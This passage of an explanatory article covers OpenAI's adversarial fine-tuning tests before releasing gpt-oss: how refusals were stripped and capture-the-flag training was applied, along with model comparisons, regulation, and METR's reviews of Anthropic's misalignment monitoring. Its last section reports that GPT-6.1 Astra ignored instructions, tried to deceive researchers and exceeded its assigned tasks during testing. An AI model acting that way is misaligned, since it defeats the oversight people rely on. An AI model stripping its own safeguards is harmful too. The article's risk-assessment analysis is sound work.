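| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

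Every model scored below the median expert's 42% on mistakes in published procedures. Scientists with doctorates wrote down the unpublished procedures, which they had used themselves and which weren't available online, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The specialised training apparently added less. gpt-oss may have already learned most of what the training could teach, or the training data may have been too limited to add much.

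The study also tested whether using less biology text in pretraining had helped. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities. Once researchers had removed the refusals from both, the two did about equally well on biology. The apparent conflict with the results of *Deep Ignorance* may arise because halving a dataset is very different from removing it, since the remaining half can still cover most of the same material. The two models may also have differed in other ways that affected their knowledge of biology.

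### Cybersecurity training on contest tasks

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs to find hidden text. They trained the model on 264 challenges, including ones from school and university contests, and kept the professional ones for testing. They also tested it on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to combine many steps. The model could search the web, but the researchers blocked sites with published solutions.

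After the training, the model's score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, broke into any of the simulated networks without hints.

The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, unlike in biology. Browsing rarely helped either, since the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something helpful in only 4%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to weaknesses that had little to do with hacking, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

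The researchers tried several other methods, none of which raised the score by more than four points. An attacker could also let the model attempt each challenge many times. The researchers extended the trend in their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That could be practical for someone looking for flaws in a private copy of a program, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

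### Why OpenAI released the model

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity even after the fine-tuning. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, since on most tests at least one existing open model scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release, though they acknowledge that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability.

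Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. They received an early draft and unpublished details of the training, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. The extra training on laboratory mistakes and one of the new tests came from this review. OpenAI took the review seriously, but it still ran the fine-tuning itself and decided when it had done enough.

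### How hard the developer tries

A weak attack can make an unsafe model look safe, so the test's reliability depends on how hard the developer tries to break the model's safeguards. TamperBench showed how much more damage an attacker can do by searching over training settings. The company that runs the test usually wants to release the model, which gives it an incentive to use a weak attack.

OpenAI's cybersecurity result is hard to interpret because when training barely improves a model, either the model was already near its limit or the training was poor. Wallace and colleagues favour the first explanation, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools. That explanation is plausible, and their failed attempts with other methods support it. But they also list reasons to think someone could do better: their training sets were small, they had no examples of previously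 unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model only basic tools.

They also didn't train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, and they acknowledge that doing so might have improved the model further. This omission is important because training on the missing text is the obvious way to attack a filtered model, and O'Brien and colleagues used it.

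Even a strong test attack shows only what was possible when the developer ran it. An attacker can keep the weights for years and use training methods or tools that didn't exist then. Many of the failings that held gpt-oss back in cybersecurity, such as bad time management, seem partly correctable with better supporting software. But better open models will probably be available by then, so an attacker may have little reason to improve an old one.

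### Which models to compare with

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the rival open models, because it lacked the capacity to fine-tune them all. The comparison therefore understates what an attacker could do with the rivals. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, since a rival that matches gpt-oss without such training could presumably do better with it.

The comparison with o3 has a different problem, because people could use o3 only as a hosted model with OpenAI's other safeguards in place. Removing o3's refusals for the test helps show what someone could get by evading those safeguards, but evading them takes effort and risks detection. A model that people can download can therefore be more dangerous than a hosted model with the same score.

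Timing mattered too. When OpenAI began its tests, its main open-weight comparison was DeepSeek R1. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI cites their results as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. A model that looks too dangerous in June might pass unchanged in August because a competitor has released something similar.

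### A limit that rises with every release

If every developer may go slightly beyond the best available model, the best available model keeps improving. Starting from a score of C₀, after n releases it could reach:

```
C_n = C₀ + n·δ
```

The magicians' chatbot explained 43 tricks, three more than the best rival. If each later developer releases a chatbot that explains three more than the last, the seventh release, counting the magicians' as the first, will explain 61 and pass the fixed limit of 60. Each developer could still truthfully say that its own release made little difference.

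Wallace and colleagues warn about this in their own paper and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as the difference from other models. A developer that used only the comparison would accept whatever level of risk its least cautious competitor accepted. OpenAI's test also included a fixed limit.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. But if Anthropic is right, any developer could now release an equally dangerous model and correctly say it is no worse than what people already have.

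Comparing one model with another also remains common. Reflection, for example, used Kimi K3 as the benchmark in its trial of Beam with novices, though that trial did not test harmful fine-tuning.

The best closed models are now far more capable than o3. In August 2025, OpenAI considered every model it had evaluated to be well below "High" in cybersecurity. A year later, it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the level above "High" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI designated Astra "Critical" when it released the model in September. This means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

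*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, open models could match the September version of Astra between January and April 2027. A test that compares a new open model only with other open models might not stop any of the releases leading up to that point.

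### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet those duties. Companies that sign it commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they plan to release the model. When they test a model, they have to try at least as hard to bring out its capabilities as a realistic attacker would, and the code mentions fine-tuning as one way to do so. A developer of a highly capable open-weight model would struggle to meet these commitments without something similar to OpenAI's procedure, although the code doesn't prescribe it. The Commission's AI Office oversees compliance.

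The code also requires companies to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights people can already download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But each stronger open-weight release removes the duty to guard some closed models, so the capability level at which the duty applies rises too.

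California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, how it uses outside evaluators and how it secures the weights of unreleased models. The law largely leaves the rules themselves to the company. It doesn't require harmful fine-tuning before a release, or set a capability level above which a company must keep the weights private. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which makes it harder for a company to ignore its own rules.

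Both sets of rules are aimed at developers, but many people get altered models from sites where other users have uploaded them. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper and colleagues, October 2026) examines how mistakes by distributors and governments, as well as developers, could contribute to an AI-assisted terrorist attack.

### What companies require of themselves

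OpenAI has the most specific position on fine-tuning. The gpt-oss model card says that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover "a reasonable range of ways" an attacker could alter the model, including fine-tuning. The word "reasonable" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, and its own Safety Advisory Group reviews the result.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, recommends stronger security for a model's weights as the model reaches more dangerous capability levels, because anyone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

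In 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unilateral promises to slow or stop development if it can't show that the risks are under control, according to Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also objected that a separate compliance framework contains nothing binding on the use of models inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that both documents needed the flexibility, and pointed to costly decisions the company had made for safety, including its strict filters on biology.

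Anthropic introduced classifiers to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own risk report. The gap shows why someone needs to check that the safeguards in a written policy are switched on.

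OpenAI tightened security around its model weights in 2026. After an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on August 28, once new requirements were in place. For GPT-6 Astra, it also encrypted saved copies of the model and added an alignment test that can block even internal use.

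### METR's review of Anthropic's models

Closed models also need to be assessed for risk before people use them, including the risk of harmful actions a model might take on its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that their known misalignment would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

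In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

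OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss rested on much the same reasoning. Its researchers had removed the refusals easily, so the case for release depended on what the model still couldn't do. This can be a good reason to release a particular model, but it is little help in judging the next one. If a more capable model exceeds the limit, the developer will need safeguards that work, and the earlier test provides no evidence that it has them.

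METR's two November reports suggest that this moment may be close for at least one kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

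How much an outsider can check depends on the company. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its November work, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as explained in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

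### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The News International in *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

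OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved, not because of what someone might do with it after fine-tuning. According to the summary in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks during testing. Gangwar also notes that OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help, an ability that makes such failings more dangerous.

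The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests can lead it to cancel a valuable product. It doesn't show how many similar problems the tests miss, or whether the standard for passing was right, since OpenAI both ran the tests and set the standard. When SecureBio found that an early version of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, lacked biology refusals, OpenAI could correct the model because the company still controlled every copy. If OpenAI had already published the weights, anyone could have kept using the uncorrected version.
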